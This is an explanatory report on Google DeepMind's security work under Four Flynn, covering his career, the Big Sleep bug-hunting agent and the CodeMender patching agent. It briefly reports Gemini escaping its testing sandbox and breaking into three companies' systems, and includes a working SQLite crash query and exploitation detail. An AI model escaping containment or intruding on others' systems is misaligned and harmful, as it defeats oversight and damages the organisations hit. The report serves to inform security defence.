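# Google DeepMind's security leadership under Four Flynn

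## Who leads security at Google DeepMind, and what do they say about AI and cyber risk?

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence (AI) lab. It develops Gemini, the family of AI models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products. DeepMind began in London in 2010 as an independent research company. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it in April 2023 with Google Brain, an AI group started inside Google. John Flynn, who goes by "Four", took charge of the lab's security in May 2024 as vice president of security and privacy. His job is to protect the lab, its models and their users from attack. His group also builds AI tools that find and repair weaknesses in software, including software that Google did not write.

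Every large program contains bugs, or programming mistakes. A bug is a vulnerability if an attacker can use it to make the program do something its owner did not want, such as hand over private data. An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a working exploit proves that the vulnerability is real. A patch is a change to the code that removes a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about or have not yet fixed. The name refers to the number of days they have had to deal with it.

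An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal in many steps, using tools such as a code browser or a debugger (a program for inspecting other programs as they run). Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, outside its developer's control, so weights are among the most valuable things an AI lab has to protect.

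### Flynn's career

Flynn's parents were American aid diplomats and Peace Corps volunteers, and he spent parts of his childhood in Kenya, Liberia and Sri Lanka. In an interview for SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*, a series on chief information security officers, he recalled tear gas in the playground and a school that burned down. He traced his choice of career to those years and to an early obsession with computers. After earning a degree in computer engineering at the University of Minnesota, he joined the Peace Corps and taught information security in Belize. He then earned a master's degree at night while working as a security engineer at George Washington University.

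Flynn worked at Google from 2005 to 2011, in the early years of its security team, and managed security operations. The main security event of that period was Operation Aurora. In January 2010 Google disclosed that attackers in China had broken into its corporate network the month before, stolen intellectual property, and targeted the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers got in through a zero-day vulnerability in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. The same campaign hit at least twenty other companies.

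Flynn worked on the response and on the internal project that became BeyondCorp. Most companies then guarded the edge of their network and trusted whatever was inside it, so an intruder who had taken over one employee's computer could easily move on to other systems. Under BeyondCorp's approach, which the industry calls "zero trust", no user or device gets access merely for being inside the network. Each request has to come from an identified person on a known machine in good condition, and the checks are the same in the office as in a café.

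Flynn next worked at Facebook, where he was Information Security Director, according to his own *Testimony of John Flynn* (2018) and SecurityWeek. The senator who introduced him at a 2018 hearing said he had led infrastructure security there (Senate Commerce Committee, *Data Security and Bug Bounty Programs*, 2019). Flynn's testimony is the better source for the title, and the senator may have been describing the work. Flynn moved to Uber in July 2015 as chief information security officer and later held a similar post at Amazon before joining DeepMind.

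### What he told the Senate about Uber

The best-documented episode of Flynn's career is a breach at Uber, because he had to explain it to a Senate subcommittee on 6 February 2018. On 14 November 2016, an anonymous emailer told Uber's security team that he had the company's data and demanded a six-figure payment. Within 24 hours, engineers directed by Flynn traced the data to backup files in Uber's storage on Amazon's cloud service. The intruders had found the key to that storage in code that Uber's engineers kept in a private area of GitHub, a site where programmers work on code together. Flynn's team replaced the key and added a second login check for GitHub.

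The files held information on about 57 million people, including some 600,000 drivers whose licence numbers the intruders took. Uber paid the two men $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers to report vulnerabilities. In exchange, the men assured Uber that they had destroyed the data. Uber did not tell its users or the authorities about the breach until November 2017.

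Flynn told the senators that it was wrong not to disclose the breach earlier, and that a bounty programme was not an appropriate way to deal with extortionists. He argued that researchers report a weakness, whereas these intruders had used one to download data and then asked for money. He said that he had led the technical repair and had not dealt with the intruders himself, and that Joe Sullivan, the company's chief security officer and his boss, had led the overall response and the effort to identify them.

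That account of the division of labour comes from Flynn himself, who was working for Uber when he gave it. Uber confirmed the dates and sums in a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, and said it had dismissed two employees who had led the response and failed to disclose it. Flynn was not one of them, since he still had his job when he testified. Senator Richard Blumenthal was much blunter than Flynn and called the secret payment "morally wrong and legally reprehensible".

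Flynn also defended bug bounties in general. Uber's programme had helped to fix more than 800 vulnerabilities for about $1.3 million, or roughly $1,600 each, which is cheap compared with a breach. But the intruders had got in with a key that someone left in a file, not through the kind of bug that bounty hunters find. Blumenthal cited an estimate by the Online Trust Alliance, an industry group, that 93% of breaches in 2017 came from poor security practice of this sort rather than software vulnerabilities. The figure is old and its method is unclear, but it implies a limit on how much even a perfect bug-finding tool could prevent.

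### The team and its neighbours inside Google

Flynn's most frequent co-author is Raluca Ada Popa, a security researcher from the University of California, Berkeley. In *Introducing CodeMender*, Popa and Flynn (2025) announced an AI agent that repairs vulnerabilities. Nine months later, in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, Popa and Flynn (2026) announced a Gemini model for security work. Popa has also written with Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at the lab. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's approach to safeguards for its newest model.

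Elie Bursztein, a distinguished research scientist, joined Google in 2011 and DeepMind in 2023, a year before Flynn. He leads the development of Sec-Gemini, an AI system for cybersecurity, and has contributed to Google's Secure AI Framework, its guidance on protecting AI systems. Before that, he conceived Password Checkup, a service that warns people when their passwords appear in stolen data.

Vijay Bolina and Ben Laurie led security at DeepMind before Flynn. Laurie was a veteran Google engineer and founding director of the Apache Software Foundation. Business Insider's *Google DeepMind has a new head of security* covered his appointment as head of security and transparency, which came while DeepMind was still separate from Google Brain.

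Several other Google teams do security work, and readers of Google's announcements can easily credit the wrong one:

- Project Zero looks for zero-days in widely used software, whoever makes it. It works with DeepMind on Big Sleep, an AI agent that hunts for vulnerabilities.
- Google Threat Intelligence tracks hacking groups and what they do. It includes Mandiant, the firm that analysed the stolen Uber data in 2017 and that Google bought five years later.
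- Google Cloud protects its business customers and sells them security products, CodeMender now among them. It has its own chief information security officer, Chris Betz, whom Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* mentioned in July 2026.
- A central engineering team for privacy, safety and security builds the protections that all of Google's products share. Royal Hansen led it until recently, according to the biography *Royal Hansen, VP of Engineering, Google* (2025), which Congress published for a hearing that December.

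On 5 August 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told staff about a new management structure in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Hassabis became DeepMind's chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Fortune (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president under Pichai. Kavukcuoglu works from California, and Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, read the change as a shift of power away from London.

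In early September, Google also planned to move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), some people inside the company worried that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models.

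The latest dated evidence of Flynn in the role is the announcement he signed with Popa on 21 July 2026, just before these events. His name is not on the October post about Gemini 4 Argon, but that is weak evidence of anything, since people other than the head of security write many such posts and his closest collaborator signed this one.

### Flynn on attackers, defenders and chance

Flynn gave his fullest public statement of his views in the SecurityWeek interview, which dates to about the middle of 2025, since he said he was a year into the job. He said he expected the existing threats of attacks by skilled state hackers, extortion and intellectual property theft to continue, rather than AI bringing a wholly new set of dangers. He focused on how AI makes the attackers more effective.

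When asked whether AI was a threat or a benefit to security, Flynn answered "Both". He said AI would help people carry out attacks but was also "a big part of the solution", both to old problems and to the ones it creates. He gave three examples from his group's work: finding vulnerabilities in code, fixing them automatically, and having AI write safer code. The last would matter most if it worked, because it would prevent vulnerabilities instead of fixing them later. In 2025 it was an intention, and Flynn offered no measurements for it in the interview. He was also speaking as an officer of a company that sells AI for writing code.

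His most technical point was that AI systems are "probabilistic". The same model can give two different answers to the same prompt. Older software is mostly deterministic. The same input triggers the same bug every time, and once a programmer patches the bug, the old exploit stops working. With a language model, a defender cannot conclude from one failed attempt that an attack does not work. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. Defenders therefore have to measure how often attacks succeed and put further barriers behind the model for when they do.

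The interviewer, Kevin Townsend, questioned the word "probabilistic." He suggested that people might use "probability" only to cover for ignorance, and that someone who knew exactly why a model made an error could stop it from happening again. He also proposed an alternative description from chaos theory, in which a system follows fixed rules but is so sensitive to small differences that nobody can predict it. Flynn maintained that "probabilistic" was a fair description.

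Flynn and Townsend both have a point. Developers can turn off most of the randomness in a model's output, so the same prompt gets nearly the same answer each time, and Flynn's example is then much weaker. But a small change in wording can still make the model behave differently, which is closer to what Townsend describes. In practice, defenders face much the same problem either way, because nobody can test every wording in advance.

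Flynn values humility most in a security leader. AI security still has many unknowns, he said, and he had seen leaders fail to tell good solutions from bad ones because of hubris. He had taught himself much of what he knew about AI in his own time, and he did not claim to be a scientist, though he had scientists on his team. He also values curiosity, which he thinks the profession has partly lost since the days when only obsessives did the job.

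He discussed these subjects for a wider audience in October 2025, in two episodes of the lab's podcast with the mathematician Hannah Fry. Google DeepMind's *Pt.1 Beyond Phishing* (2025) appeared on 9 October. Google DeepMind's *Pt.2 Beyond Phishing* (2025) followed a week later and covered who attackers are, what drives them and how to stop social engineering, which means tricking people instead of machines. He and Fry discussed passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key on the user's device, leaving nothing to type into a fake login page. They also discussed risk-based authentication, which demands extra proof when a login looks unusual, and the security and privacy problems that autonomous agents may bring.

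The same month, Flynn and Evan Kotsovinos, a vice president for privacy, safety and security, wrote a post for Google called *How we're securing the AI frontier*. They warned that criminals and state-backed attackers were already exploring AI, but said AI could also be a "game-changing" tool that would give defenders a decisive advantage. The post, which accompanied a set of product announcements, was much more confident than Flynn had been a few months earlier, when he recommended humility.

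In 2026 Flynn focused more on the agents themselves. In June, *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (Kahn, 2026) reported his view that fixed permissions tied to a job role suit AI agents badly. By July, Popa and Flynn were saying that agents were getting better at finding vulnerabilities faster than defenders can fix them. They therefore argued for giving defenders cheap, capable tools early.

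### Hassabis's warning

Hassabis put the danger more starkly at Ireland's International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026, after a year in which AI agents had repeatedly broken into other organisations' systems. Geller (2026) had reported in September, in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, that Google's Gemini escaped its testing environment and got into the systems of three other companies. At the summit, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for tech sovereignty, said that such incidents undermine trust in the technology (The Irish Times, *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit*, 2026).

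Hassabis called the hacks "early warning shots". According to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026), he said today's systems are not yet powerful enough to cause major damage, but that bigger incidents could arrive within a year or two if security does not catch up. InternetUA's *Глава Google DeepMind попередив про загрозу масштабних кібератак за допомогою ШІ* (2026), citing Reuters, gives a looser timetable of as early as next year or within the next few years.

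He wanted AI companies to borrow protective practices from biology and nuclear energy, and he backed an international body to set safety standards for advanced AI. He said the body's certification should be proportionate to the risk and able to change quickly, so that it wouldn't hold up innovation. He had not signed a letter from more than 400 scientists calling for similar limits.

Flynn's and Hassabis's views differ partly because Flynn gave most of his general views in 2025, before these break-ins. They were also talking about different attackers. In the SecurityWeek interview, Flynn was discussing people who use AI as a tool, and he described their aims as familiar. Hassabis was discussing incidents in which the intruder was an AI agent that no criminal had sent. A security team can build most of Flynn's remedies, whereas Hassabis, who had handed over the daily running of the lab two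 months earlier, was asking for help from the rest of the industry and from governments.

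## How does Big Sleep find vulnerabilities, and what has it found?

Big Sleep, the bug-hunting agent from Project Zero and DeepMind, reads source code, works out where a mistake might be, and then tries to crash the program to prove the mistake is real. The work began at Project Zero in mid-2023, about a year before Flynn took over DeepMind's security.

Fuzzing, the established automatic method, tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary those further. Every bug found this way comes with an input that reproduces it. But fuzzing doesn't involve understanding the program, so a fuzzer can run for a very long time without triggering a bug that appears only under an unusual combination of conditions.

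### From Naptime to Big Sleep

Project Zero researchers Glazunov and Brand (2024) described an early version of Big Sleep in June 2024. They called it Naptime because it might one day let them nap while it did their job. Naptime was a harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control logic that turn a model into an agent for one kind of work. They tried it with models from both OpenAI and Google.

They tested it on CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from Meta on which language models had done badly. Glazunov and Brand thought the tests were unrealistically hard. Each one gave the model a whole source file and asked for an input that would break the program, with no room to reason and no chance to try anything out. Naptime let the model work more as a human researcher does, in a loop:

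1. The agent reads the code with a browser that shows any function and every place where the program uses it.
2. It writes out a hypothesis about what could go wrong, and uses the programming language Python to build an input that should trigger the problem.
3. It runs the program on that input in a debugger, where it can pause at a chosen line and inspect the values.
4. If the program crashes, the agent reports success and a separate controller checks the crash. If not, the agent revises its hypothesis or gives up.

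Glazunov and Brand also built the target programs with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it accesses memory it should not. Many memory errors do no visible damage at first, and AddressSanitizer turns them into crashes that the controller can detect.

The automatic check for a crash is the most important part of the design, because a language model can write a convincing report about a flaw that does not exist. A crash proves that there is a bug, but not that an attacker could exploit it. The check also misses some serious vulnerabilities that cause no crash, such as a missing password check.

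Glazunov and Brand reported scores up to 20 times higher than Meta's. On tests involving buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 to a perfect 1.00. That comparison favors Naptime because the old score came from one attempt per problem and the new one from the best of ten or more. With 20 attempts each, the two methods scored 0.20 and 1.00, which is still a large gain. On a harder set of memory problems, GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.76, but the researchers noticed that many of the problems had an easy, unintended solution. With that solution removed, the score fell to 0.55.

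The researchers cautioned that every test program contained a bug and that the agent knew how to deliver its input, whereas much of the work in real research is finding the right place to look.

### The 2024 SQLite flaw

In November 2024, Google Project Zero announced the first vulnerability that Big Sleep, formerly Naptime, had found in real software. The flaw was in SQLite, a small database engine that many phones, browsers and apps use.

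The team had made the search easier by using variant analysis, which means looking for flaws similar to one already fixed. Programmers often repeat a mistake, or fix it in one place and miss it in another, and Project Zero kept seeing attacks that used variants of patched vulnerabilities. An old flaw also gives an AI agent a concrete starting point in a large program.

The researchers collected recent changes to SQLite's code and discarded the trivial ones. For each remaining change, they gave the agent the programmer's description and the changed lines, and asked it to look for related problems in the current code. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

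The flaw Big Sleep found in SQLite is in how one function handles column numbers. When a query filters on a column, SQLite refers to the column by number. Ordinary columns are numbered from 0, and −1 stands for the row's built-in ID. The function, part of a feature that generates series of numbers, subtracts 1 from the column number and uses the result as a position in an array of seven integers, where the valid positions are 0 to 6. If the query filters on the row ID, the function computes −1 − 1 = −2, and the program writes to memory two places before the array begins.

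In the team's tests, that memory held part of a pointer, the address of the search condition the program was processing. The program overwrote 32 bits of the address and then used the altered address on the next pass through the loop. Attackers can sometimes take over a program by corrupting an address like this, so the team judged the flaw likely to be exploitable.

The agent did not go straight to it. It started from a large change to the way SQLite handles search conditions on virtual tables, whose contents come from code rather than from stored data. It suspected a mistake in two functions that the change had touched, and tried to run a modified version of the programmers' own test. The run failed because the test needed an add-on that this copy of SQLite lacked. The agent then searched the code for a virtual table it could use instead and picked the number-series feature. This query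 was enough to crash the program:

`SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;`

The crash was in a different function from the two the model had suspected. The model had started with a vague hypothesis and explained the cause accurately only after the crash. So the ability to run experiments seems to have mattered at least as much as the model's initial reading of the code.

The researchers had also given it a test build of SQLite, with built-in checks that stop the program when a value is out of range. One of those checks caught the −2. A normal release has no such check and would have corrupted memory.

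SQLite's developers fixed the flaw in early October 2024, on the day they received the report. It had not yet appeared in an official release, so ordinary users were not at risk. Google believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. The claim depends on the word "exploitable" because Team Atlanta, a competitor in a US government contest for AI security tools, had found a less serious SQLite bug earlier that year. That discovery gave the Big Sleep team the idea of testing on SQLite.

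### Why fuzzing had missed it

The team found fairly mundane reasons why no fuzzer had caught the bug, even though SQLite is heavily tested and a one-line query could crash it. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, tested SQLite without the number-series feature. Another fuzzing setup contained an older version of the function, without the bug. A third setup could have reached the bug, but few people seemed to use it.

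The researchers then ran the AFL fuzzer on the same kind of program they had given the agent. They checked that the fuzzer's starting examples included the necessary keywords, but it did not find the flaw in 150 CPU-hours. Adding the keywords to its dictionary did not help much. It seemed to find the flaw quickly only if it started from an example very close to the crashing query.

This is suggestive, but a weak test of fuzzing in general. A 16-core machine gets through 150 CPU-hours in less than ten hours, and AFL is poorly suited to SQL because most random changes to a query make it invalid. The team did not report how many code changes the agent had worked through without success, so nobody can compare the efficiency of the two methods. The team thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. That judgment was about an experimental agent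 running a 2024 model, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

### The 2025 case that Google says stopped an attack

In July 2025, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote in *A summer of security* that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw (Walker, 2025). It was a critical vulnerability known only to attackers, who were about to use it, he wrote. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled such an attack.

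The vulnerability is listed as CVE-2025-6965 in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. SQLite's maintainers said that an attacker who could run arbitrary SQL commands might cause a number to overflow, making the program read past the end of an array. The flaw affected every version before 3.50.2, which came out in late June. Its severity score was 7.2 out of 10, which is "high" on the standard scale, where "critical" starts at 9.

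In the fullest account of the discovery, Google told The Hacker News that its threat intelligence group had found signs that attackers were preparing to use a zero-day, but could not tell what the vulnerability was. The group passed those limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google Threat Intelligence, added in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Joyce, 2025) that a person doing the same job would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand. If her description is right, the agent again had a small part of the code to concentrate on, and people had given it the reason to look there.

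Google did not name the attackers and refused to give SecurityWeek technical details. SecurityWeek could not establish what clues the agent had received or how Google knew that an attack was coming (*Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*).

Outsiders can therefore confirm that the vulnerability was real and that SQLite fixed it, but they have only Google's word that attackers had found it and were about to use it. SecurityWeek found no reports of anyone using a SQLite flaw in a real attack, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had none in its list of exploited vulnerabilities, though that list is incomplete. This fits Google's account that it acted before the attackers did, but it would also fit if the threat had never been serious. There are good reasons to keep intelligence sources secret, but this is the most impressive claim about Big Sleep and one of the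 hardest to check.

### The later record

On 4 August 2025, Google announced 20 vulnerabilities that Big Sleep had found in a large-scale run. According to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*, the affected programs included a multimedia framework, an image converter, printer software and the Redis database. The flaws' potential impact ranged from low to high. Google withheld the details until the maintainers had fixed the flaws, so the findings were hard to judge at the time.

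Google emphasised that the agent had found and reproduced each flaw without human help. But a Google spokesperson told TechCrunch that a human expert checked the reports before they went out, according to Slashdot's *Google Says Its AI-Based Bug Hunter Found 20 Security Vulnerabilities*. Google did not say how many reports the experts had rejected, so it is unclear whether the 20 good reports reflect a very reliable agent or a lot of human sorting.

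Apple has provided better outside evidence, since it competes with Google and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the agent's successes. The Hacker News (2025) reported that in November 2025 Apple credited Big Sleep with finding five flaws in WebKit, Safari's browser engine, that could crash the browser or corrupt its memory. In January 2026 Apple added an entry to *About the security content of Safari 26.2* crediting Big Sleep with one more, CVE-2025-46299, which could let a malicious web page expose some of the app's internal data.

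Google lists Big Sleep's disclosed findings on a public issue tracker but does not appear to have published a total for 2026. The Big Sleep team was still active in July 2026, when it built its own test of the Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Google DeepMind (2026).

### The dispute with FFmpeg

Some recipients of Big Sleep's reports were not grateful. FFmpeg is a collection of code for reading and converting audio and video. Chrome, Firefox, YouTube and the VLC player use it, and volunteers write almost all of it.

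Michael Niedermayer, an FFmpeg developer, told the project's mailing list on 8 August that reports were arriving faster and that some now came entirely from AI, "that is 'google big sleep'" (Niedermayer, 2025, *fuzzer and security issues*). He said the stream of security issues was one reason version 8.0 was late. He also counted 57 open issues that OSS-Fuzz had found through ordinary fuzzing, 17 of them security vulnerabilities.

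The argument became public that autumn over a bug in FFmpeg's code for a LucasArts video format. The bug affected the first 10 to 20 frames of the 1995 game *Rebel Assault II*, according to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*. FFmpeg's volunteers fixed it, but asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar companies to search hobbyists' code with AI and then expect volunteers to fix the bugs. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the August and September entries on Google's tracker were mostly of low or medium severity and came without patches.

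The volunteers also objected to Google's timetable. Under a policy that Project Zero began trying out in July 2025, Google announces a vulnerability's existence within about a week of reporting it. A 90-day countdown to disclosure runs whether or not a patch is ready.

Jacobs reports in *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* that Google's security team argued the policy speeds up repairs and makes software makers more accountable. This general defence did not answer the complaint about who should do the work. Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard also defended publication as a public good. On the other side, Jacobs cited Nick Wellnhofer, who gave up maintaining libxml2, another very widely used free software project, because of the number of minor security reports and the lack of pay.

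The age of the game is the weaker argument, because an attacker can make a malicious file in an obsolete format and send it to any program that still accepts that format. The complaint about labour is stronger. Google profits from FFmpeg's code, and an agent that makes bugs easier to find does not by itself make them easier to fix. That October Google announced CodeMender, an agent that writes patches, which at least addresses the work of fixing bugs.

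### How AI is changing the flaws that people find

The most recent broad evidence is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026. It covers vulnerabilities in general, regardless of who found them. The number disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August.

The group also separated the vulnerabilities that AI had probably helped to find from the rest. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reported how the two sets differed. Remote code execution (RCE) lets an attacker run their own commands on someone else's machine.

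| January to August 2026 | Probably found with AI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Allow remote code execution | 50% | 26% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |

By these figures, about 3% of each group was above medium risk. So the AI-assisted finds were more often medium than low risk, but no more likely to be in the top categories. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that high-risk disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, but were still only 3% of the total.

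The comparison has several weaknesses. The risk ratings are Google's own rather than the industry's standard scores. Finders do not always mention AI's role, so public records undercount it, and some AI discoveries are probably in the "others" column. Google also thinks much of the difference arises because researchers tend to point their agents at critical systems instead of scanning everything. A human expert who did the same would also find more serious flaws.

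The doubling also does not show how much AI contributed. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* that a few vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink, accounted for many of the disclosures. Submissions to the US government's vulnerability database had already risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025.

Attackers have also become busier, exploiting 141 different vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days rose only from about eight a month to 11, although there were 22 in August. Most of the growth came from vulnerabilities that were already public. Google suspects that attackers are using AI to study patches and work out what they fix, which is close to what Big Sleep did with SQLite's code changes. In one case, an agent from Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's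 remote-access software. Attackers were exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

That example is not typical. The security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 vulnerabilities whose discovery was publicly credited to AI in the first half of 2026, and attackers had exploited 14 of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* put the exploited share at 1.3%, about the same as for vulnerabilities in general. VulnCheck also looked at Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use a restricted Anthropic model to secure their software. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings, of which 126 had become published CVE entries.

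## How does CodeMender repair code, and how well does it work?

When Popa and Flynn announced CodeMender in October 2025, they expected AI to find vulnerabilities faster than people alone could fix them. FFmpeg's volunteers were already complaining about much the same problem. CodeMender is an agent that works out what caused a vulnerability, writes a patch and tests it before a person sees it. It can also rewrite code that has no known flaw to make a whole type of mistake much harder to exploit.

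### From a crash to a patch

The first version ran on Gemini Deep Think, a form of Gemini that spends longer reasoning before it answers. It repaired a vulnerability in four steps:

1. The agent looks for the root cause, using a debugger, a source code browser and other analysis tools.
2. It writes a patch for that cause.
3. Automatic checks test whether the patch removes the cause, keeps the program working as before and follows the project's style. If a check fails, the agent revises the patch.
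4. A human researcher reviews the patches that pass, before anyone sends them to the project's maintainers.

The analysis tools compensate for one another's weaknesses. Static analysis examines code without running it, while dynamic analysis examines it as it runs. The agent also uses fuzzing and differential testing, which runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. An SMT solver determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. For instance, it could check whether any input would push an array index past the last valid position.

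CodeMender also uses a second language model as a critic, which compares the old and new code to look for unwanted changes in behaviour. This is a weaker check than a compiler or a test, because the critic may miss the same errors as the first model. Human review was therefore an important part of the system in 2025.

In one published repair, the crash report pointed to a buffer overflow in the heap, the memory that a program sets aside while running. The underlying error was in how the program read XML, a text format in which elements sit inside other elements. The program incorrectly managed its stack, the list of elements it had opened but not yet closed. Adding a length check at the point of the crash would have left this error in place. CodeMender used the debugger's output and a code search to trace the fault to the stack, and its patch changed only a few lines.

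Another repair involved an object's lifetime, the period between a program creating a piece of data and discarding it. The agent modified the custom generator that produced some of the project's C code. Popa and Flynn chose both examples, so these cases are poor evidence of how often the agent succeeds.

### Rewriting code before anyone finds a flaw

The programming language C does not normally check whether a program stays inside an array, which is why buffer overflows are so common in older software. Programmers can add annotations that tell the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, how long each array is. With the `-fbounds-safety` setting, the compiler inserts the missing checks, and the program stops instead of accessing memory outside the array.

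Popa and Flynn's team had CodeMender add such annotations to parts of libwebp, a widely used image compression library. In 2023, attackers used a buffer overflow in libwebp (CVE-2023-4863) in a "zero-click" attack on iPhones, which works without the victim tapping anything. According to Popa and Flynn, the annotations would have made that flaw and most other overflows in the annotated code unexploitable.

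Annotating old code is tedious because one change often causes errors elsewhere. In the published examples, the agent dealt with a compiler error about the pointer `bit_depths` and recovered from a compilation error that its own annotations had caused. It also revised a function after the critic found that the new version behaved differently.

This is the most ambitious part of CodeMender because it deals with flaws that nobody has found yet. But the annotations protect only copies built with a compiler that enforces them, and an attacker may still be able to crash the program. libwebp is also Google's own project, so Google did not have to persuade outside maintainers to accept the changes.

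### What happened to the first 72 fixes

In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes, about three a week, to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code.

Popa and Flynn wrote that they had "upstreamed" the 72 fixes, which normally means that the projects had accepted them, so 72 is probably the number accepted. They also wrote that maintainers had accepted "many" of the patches submitted, but they did not say how many they had submitted, so nobody outside Google can calculate an acceptance rate. Nor did they say how many patches their own reviewers had rejected.

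They promised technical papers in the coming months. In July 2026, TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* reported that Google had still not published false-positive rates, patch acceptance rates, or data on regressions (new faults that a change introduces). Google had not published any independent tests of the system in production either.

### The managed service

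On 21 July 2026, Google Cloud began offering CodeMender to customers in preview, as Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026), in *Now in preview*, announced. The service works in three stages:

- **Find:** The agent scans the customer's code for flaws, or the customer imports a list from another scanner.
- **Verify:** The agent builds the program, writes an exploit and runs it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems.
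- **Fix:** The agent writes and tests a patch, and a second model checks that it does not disrupt the program. A developer then sees the changed lines and has to approve them before they enter the codebase.

The second stage helps security teams pick out the real flaws from long lists of warnings. But a failed exploit does not prove that a warning was false, since the agent may not have been good enough to write a working exploit.

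According to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*, the agent's reasoning runs on Google's servers, and a program on the customer's machine carries out its commands. Customers decide which directories the agent can reach and what network access it has. But the local sandbox is optional, and a customer who leaves it off would let the agent build and run exploits on an ordinary work machine.

Google's two accounts of data handling do not quite match. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel promised "zero retention of source code data". According to the documentation, Google keeps session data, including code snippets, for up to seven days so that customers can resume interrupted scans. Customers can delete the data sooner, and Google does not train models on it.

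The announcement included praise from customers. Scott Ponte, who runs security operations at the trading company Robinhood, said CodeMender consistently found critical vulnerabilities that the company's other AI tools had missed. His statement is some outside evidence, but Google selected it and it included no numbers.

The documentation lists ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash as the default model. Google announced a specialised model the same day but reserved it for governments and trusted partners, so most customers cannot expect the results Google reported for that model.

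### Why Google chose a small model

That model was Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version of the small, cheap 3.5 Flash that Google trained further to find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities. Popa and Flynn argued that a small model suits this work because a large program can follow an immense number of code paths depending on its input, and one call to an expensive model can examine only some of them. CodeMender calls Flash Cyber many times to explore more paths for the same money, then combines the results into one report.

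If a cheap model finds a particular flaw in 20% of its attempts and an expensive one finds it in 50%, five independent attempts with the cheap model would find it about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), perhaps still at lower cost. The advantage shrinks if the attempts are similar. Popa and Flynn acknowledged that basic models can keep finding the same issue, so they counted unique issues in their tests.

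Google tested this on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and gave each model the same number of calls.

| Model | Unique confirmed issues in V8 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 55 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 36 |

Flash Cyber found ten issues that both ordinary Flash and Anthropic's Opus missed. With its extra security training, it found about 17% more issues than ordinary Flash. But ordinary Flash already found 11 more issues than Opus, so more than half of Flash Cyber's lead over Opus did not come from that training. Giving each model the same number of calls also favoured the more expensive model, since Google could have bought more Flash calls for the same money. The results do not include false alarms, which take up maintainers' time.

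Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's newest model. Popa and Flynn explained why newer rivals were missing from a related test, on the system that scans new changes to Chrome's code, but not why they were missing from the V8 test. In the related test, later competing models refused the tasks because of their safety guardrails, and the same thing probably happened with V8. Google had turned off its own model's guardrails for this group of tests, so the results don't show whether Flash Cyber was better than the newest rivals or just less likely to refuse the tasks.

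One clear strength of the Chrome test was that it used vulnerabilities Google had not made public, so competing models could not have been trained on information about them. Flash Cyber did much better on the test than ordinary Flash.

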